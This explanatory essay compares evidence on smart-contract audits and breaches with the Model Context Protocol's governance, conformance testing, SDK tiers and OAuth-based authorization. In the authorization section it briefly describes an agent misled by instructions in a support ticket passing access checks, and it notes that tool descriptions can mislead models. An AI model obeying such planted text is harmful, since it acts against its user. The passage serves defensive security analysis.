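*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) compares audited and unaudited financial projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. It links thousands of projects to nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 security breaches. In its simplest analysis, audited projects were more likely than unaudited ones to suffer a breach, especially if they had hired the best-known auditors.

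Thefts from audited projects don't by themselves show that the auditors failed. Projects that rely on outside price data, move assets between blockchains or hold more money are more likely to hire an auditor, but they are also riskier or more attractive to thieves. To reduce this selection effect, Landsman and colleagues matched audited projects with similar unaudited ones. They also looked for events that might change the demand for audits without directly changing the risk, such as an FBI warning about thefts from these services.

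After these corrections, simply having an audit made no reliable difference. Audits by leading firms were associated with fewer breaches, and with smaller losses when a breach occurred. So were bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in running code.

These results are plausible but not conclusive. An FBI warning could have made developers more careful in other ways, and the estimated effect of audits would then include the effect of that extra care. "Leading" here means visible and commercially successful, which isn't a direct measure of how well a firm reads code. A leading firm may also attract clients who fix the problems it finds.

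In a simpler comparison, however, the company Exponential found a 68% greater chance of hacks and similar events among projects that had chosen not to publish an audit, DL News reports. But a project that skips an audit may also be less careful in other ways. Together, the studies suggest that a careful audit probably helps, but that the word "audited" on a project's website is very weak evidence that the project is secure.

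### Why audited projects still lose money

Most thefts from audited projects seem to involve something the auditors never looked at. According to dev.ua, 147 of 245 attacked projects had been independently audited, but only about 11% of the attacks on those projects used a flaw in a part the auditors had tested. That would be about 16 attacks. The rest involved outside infrastructure, deceived employees, code added after the audit, or normal functions that attackers learned to abuse.

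The 11% isn't an error rate for auditors, because calculating one would require counting the flaws that they found and developers fixed, which don't appear in a list of thefts.

Beyer similarly finds that stolen keys and phishing caused 44% of all losses, although auditors rarely report on either. Beyer attributes nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects to causes outside a normal audit and three to the contract code. The paper's table supports a split of eight and four, because it lists an $80 million reentrancy theft from FEI and Rari that is missing from the code-related group in the text. The four code-related thefts took $547 million, about 16% of the money lost in all twelve.

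Contract bugs look more important when measured by incidents than by dollars lost. In the second quarter of 2026, Hacken counted 67 incidents, 44 of which involved contract bugs, but those bugs caused only about 11% of the losses. An NFT collector with a few tokens in an obscure contract has more reason to care about how many incidents involve contract bugs than about their share of total losses.

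Hacken sells audits and Beyer works for a firm that does, so both have an interest in the explanation that the fault lay outside the audit's scope. That explanation is still consistent with how audits work. An auditor reviews a fixed version of one project's code. OpenZeppelin, which also sells audits, says this leaves out, among other things, the project's effects on other projects that hold its assets. Flaws that arise when separately developed components are combined are also easy to miss. The MISO fundraising platform, for example, had gone through three audits before samczsun found its batching flaw.

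Auditors' reports contain little about token standards. Only 544 of Beyer's findings (2.3%) concern compliance with a token standard, and 491 (2.1%) concern reentrancy. Reentrancy's share of findings fell from about 6% in 2022 to about 3% in 2025, but reentrancy still caused 14 of the 218 thefts, worth $256 million.

Ethereum developers seem to have learned to handle reentrancy. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that reentrancy and a type of price manipulation together fell from roughly 19% of losses in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. That share could also have fallen because other losses grew, and Immunefi benefits from good news about defences because it runs bounty programmes. But the fall is large, and developers have had standard locks against reentrancy for years.

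Many automated tools exist, but they offer limited protection. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, studied 127 major attacks and found that 32 involved types of flaw that at least one of five tools could detect. Those tools could have prevented at most 32 of the attacks, and possibly fewer, since a tool that can detect a type of flaw doesn't find every case of it. Newer tools that use language models, such as SymGPT, may do better.

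### How MCP's maintainers decide

Ethereum's and MCP's procedures both draw on the one used for the programming language Python. Becze and Jameson adapted their document from Bitcoin's rules, which came from Python's, and Model Context Protocol (2025) cites Python's proposals as an inspiration. MCP's formal process began only in July 2025, after the project had released three of the protocol's five versions.

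Anyone who wants to change the Model Context Protocol now writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. Under the protocol's published rules, the author needs a sponsor, usually one of the project's working groups, and a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, then vote over seven days, and more than half of them must vote in favour.

According to Model Context Protocol, eight people vote on changes, including two Lead Maintainers, so five can approve a change. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. Seats belong to individuals, and none are reserved for companies.

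The two procedures compare as follows for a new rule that affects how software communicates:

| | Ethereum's ERCs | MCP's SEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No vote | A majority of Core Maintainers |
| Veto | No named person | Lead Maintainers |
| Working code | Optional | Required |
| Tests | Optional | Required |
| Security section | Required | Required |
| When work stalls | Stagnant after six months of inactivity | Dormant after 180 days without a sponsor |
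| After approval | Text frozen | Later versions of MCP can replace the rule |

MCP's procedure is stricter, but it depends on the judgement of very few people. If eight maintainers all overlook the same problem, a majority vote won't reveal it. Under Ethereum's procedure, by contrast, a determined author can get a standard to Final with hardly anyone reviewing it. Because the text of a final ERC is frozen, correcting a mistake usually requires another ERC, which gives developers one more standard to reconcile.

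Since December 2025, MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By May 2026 it had 190 member organisations (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). Its eight highest-paying members each have a seat on a Technical Committee. The committee decides which new projects may join the foundation, but MCP's Core Maintainers still decide what goes into the specification. The foundation's main contribution to review is probably indirect, since a Linux Foundation company must approve any change to MCP's governance, making it harder for one firm to regain control of the protocol.

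### A test for every new rule

The biggest difference from Ethereum is that, under a rule adopted in 2026, a SEP that changes the protocol's observable behaviour can't become final until somebody has added a test for it to the shared conformance suite. According to the Model Context Protocol project, each SDK's developers translate English prose into code, and tests sometimes show that two "compliant" SDKs behave differently. A sample implementation can't settle which behaviour is correct because it shows only one reading of the text.

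Each test comes with a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, along with the check that covers it or a reason for leaving it out. If the file leaves out eight of ten requirements, a sponsor can see that and ask why. Writing the file should also expose vague wording, like ERC-20's statement that an owner must authorise a transfer "via some mechanism", while it's still easy to change.

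The requirement leaves out a good deal that matters for security, though:

- It doesn't apply to rules that became final before it took effect.
- Breaking a SHOULD produces only a warning, and a MAY needs no check.
- It exempts rules that another program can't observe, such as what a client displays to its user, and recommendations for making software harder to attack.

The last exemption is reasonable, because a test that sends messages to a client can't detect what the client displays on screen. But it covers much of what went wrong with inherited permissions. Testers can't tell from the messages whether a user understood the command they approved, or whether an application confined a local server to one folder. Somebody has to inspect the application itself, and MCP's process doesn't assign that job to anyone.

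### What an SDK's tier means

The same suite determines how the project grades its official SDKs. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No commitment |

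In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed TypeScript, Python, C# and Go in Tier 1, Java and Rust in Tier 2, and Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. An SDK can drop a tier if it fails tests continuously for four weeks.

A single grade can hide a large gap between an SDK's server and client support, as it does for the PHP SDK. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in August the SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests. It failed 38 of the 39 authorization tests. A company could therefore build a sound server with it, but would have to write most of a client's login protections itself. The PHP developers had listed the failures in their public documentation before the audit.

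A top grade guarantees less than it appears to, since Sun and colleagues were still finding gaps in the Python and TypeScript SDKs after both had passed every applicable test. The tiers also cover only the official libraries, so a developer can still write a server carelessly on a Tier 1 SDK, much as HypeBears built a flawed collection on a respected contract library.

### Rules borrowed from identity standards

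For authorization, MCP relies heavily on outside standards, which people with no connection to agents have reviewed for years. Most of its authorization rules adapt OAuth, from the IETF, and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Model Context Protocol describes six SEPs in the July 2026 revision that bring MCP closer to how companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect. One is the issuer check, which follows an IETF standard (RFC 9207).

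McCaffrey (2026), a Core Maintainer who works at Microsoft, argues in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that this check "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks". That is too optimistic, given the exception for authorization servers that leave out their name.

McCaffrey also describes Enterprise Managed Authorization, in which an organisation's own login system controls which MCP servers its employees can reach. An administrator could then cut off a server for everyone at once. But the scheme doesn't establish which of an employee's agents or sub-agents made a request, or whether the employee wanted it. An agent misled by a support ticket would pass the check because its user has access to the server.

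The Model Context Protocol's index of proposals includes support for OAuth's "client credentials", which would address another part of the identity problem by letting a program log in as itself instead of using a person's login. If an agent had its own account, its actions could be distinguished from its user's in the logs. It could also have narrower rights than the user, though someone would still have to choose those rights well.

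### Who has a reason to check

Ethereum's developers have strong reasons to find flaws before launch. Attackers can read the code and profit immediately from a theft, and developers often can't repair a contract after it launches. Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of breaches happened within six months of a project's launch. The same conditions support a market for bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. After a breach, the chance that a project starts a bounty programme within six months rises by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%.

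Auditors have weaker incentives. Anyone can call themselves an auditor, because the work requires no licence and has no generally accepted standard. An auditor loses about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a breach at a project it audited, but Landsman and colleagues found no significant loss after six months or a year.

An MCP server often runs privately, so outsiders have less chance to find its flaws and less to gain from reporting them. Its operator can usually repair it, so releasing first and fixing later is sensible for many bugs. This works badly for bugs that leak data, because an update can't retrieve what has leaked. It also depends on users learning that they need the update, and OpenCode's developers fixed a serious flaw without publishing an advisory.

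There is much less evidence on how server developers review their own work than on contract audits. Owotogbe and colleagues' survey covers the faults that MCP developers had encountered, not how they review their code. Scans like Zhou and colleagues' suggest indirectly that review is poor, but they cover public servers, which can't fairly be compared with audited financial contracts, whose developers expect attacks from the first day. Large companies may also review their private servers carefully without publishing anything about it.

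### What AI changes about the cost

Language models can already review code cheaply. Yang, Bai and Lu's checks of MCP's SDKs cost about 20 cents each. Such checks still produce false alarms, so people have to spend time confirming the results.

Formal verification gives a much stronger result. A developer states precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it for every input the statement covers. The proof covers only what the developer stated, so a library proved free of memory errors may still have other flaws. Proofs have usually been too expensive for ordinary software.

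AI is now reducing the work that machine-checked proofs require. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers used a model to put Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 11 days, a task that mathematicians had expected to take several years. The model proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems with little human guidance. Unlike mathematicians, who had agreed on what the theorem states, software developers often haven't agreed on what their program should do.

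Writing the specification is now a larger part of the work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that people can't keep up if they have to write a new specification for every program, and proposes writing one for a whole class of tasks. Interface standards suit this approach. Somebody could state once that an ERC-721 token moves only with permission from its owner or an approved operator, and a model could try to prove this for each contract. For contracts on Ethereum, the best time to do this is before deployment, because attackers can use AI to search the same public code.

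A proof of this kind wouldn't determine who may mint tokens, because ERC-721 doesn't specify it. Separate proofs for ERC-2771 and Multicall could have prevented the thirdweb flaw only if one of them had stated the assumption that a trusted forwarder always writes the end of the data. Once someone thinks to write down such an assumption, a machine can check it against every component in a library, which no human reviewer has time to do.

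The same methods can be applied to MCP's rules about messages. Tool descriptions are harder to verify because nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for a sentence to mislead a language model. Developers can avoid part of that problem by verifying the code around the model instead. For example, they could prove that a client never sends a file to a server without the user's approval, whatever the model has read.
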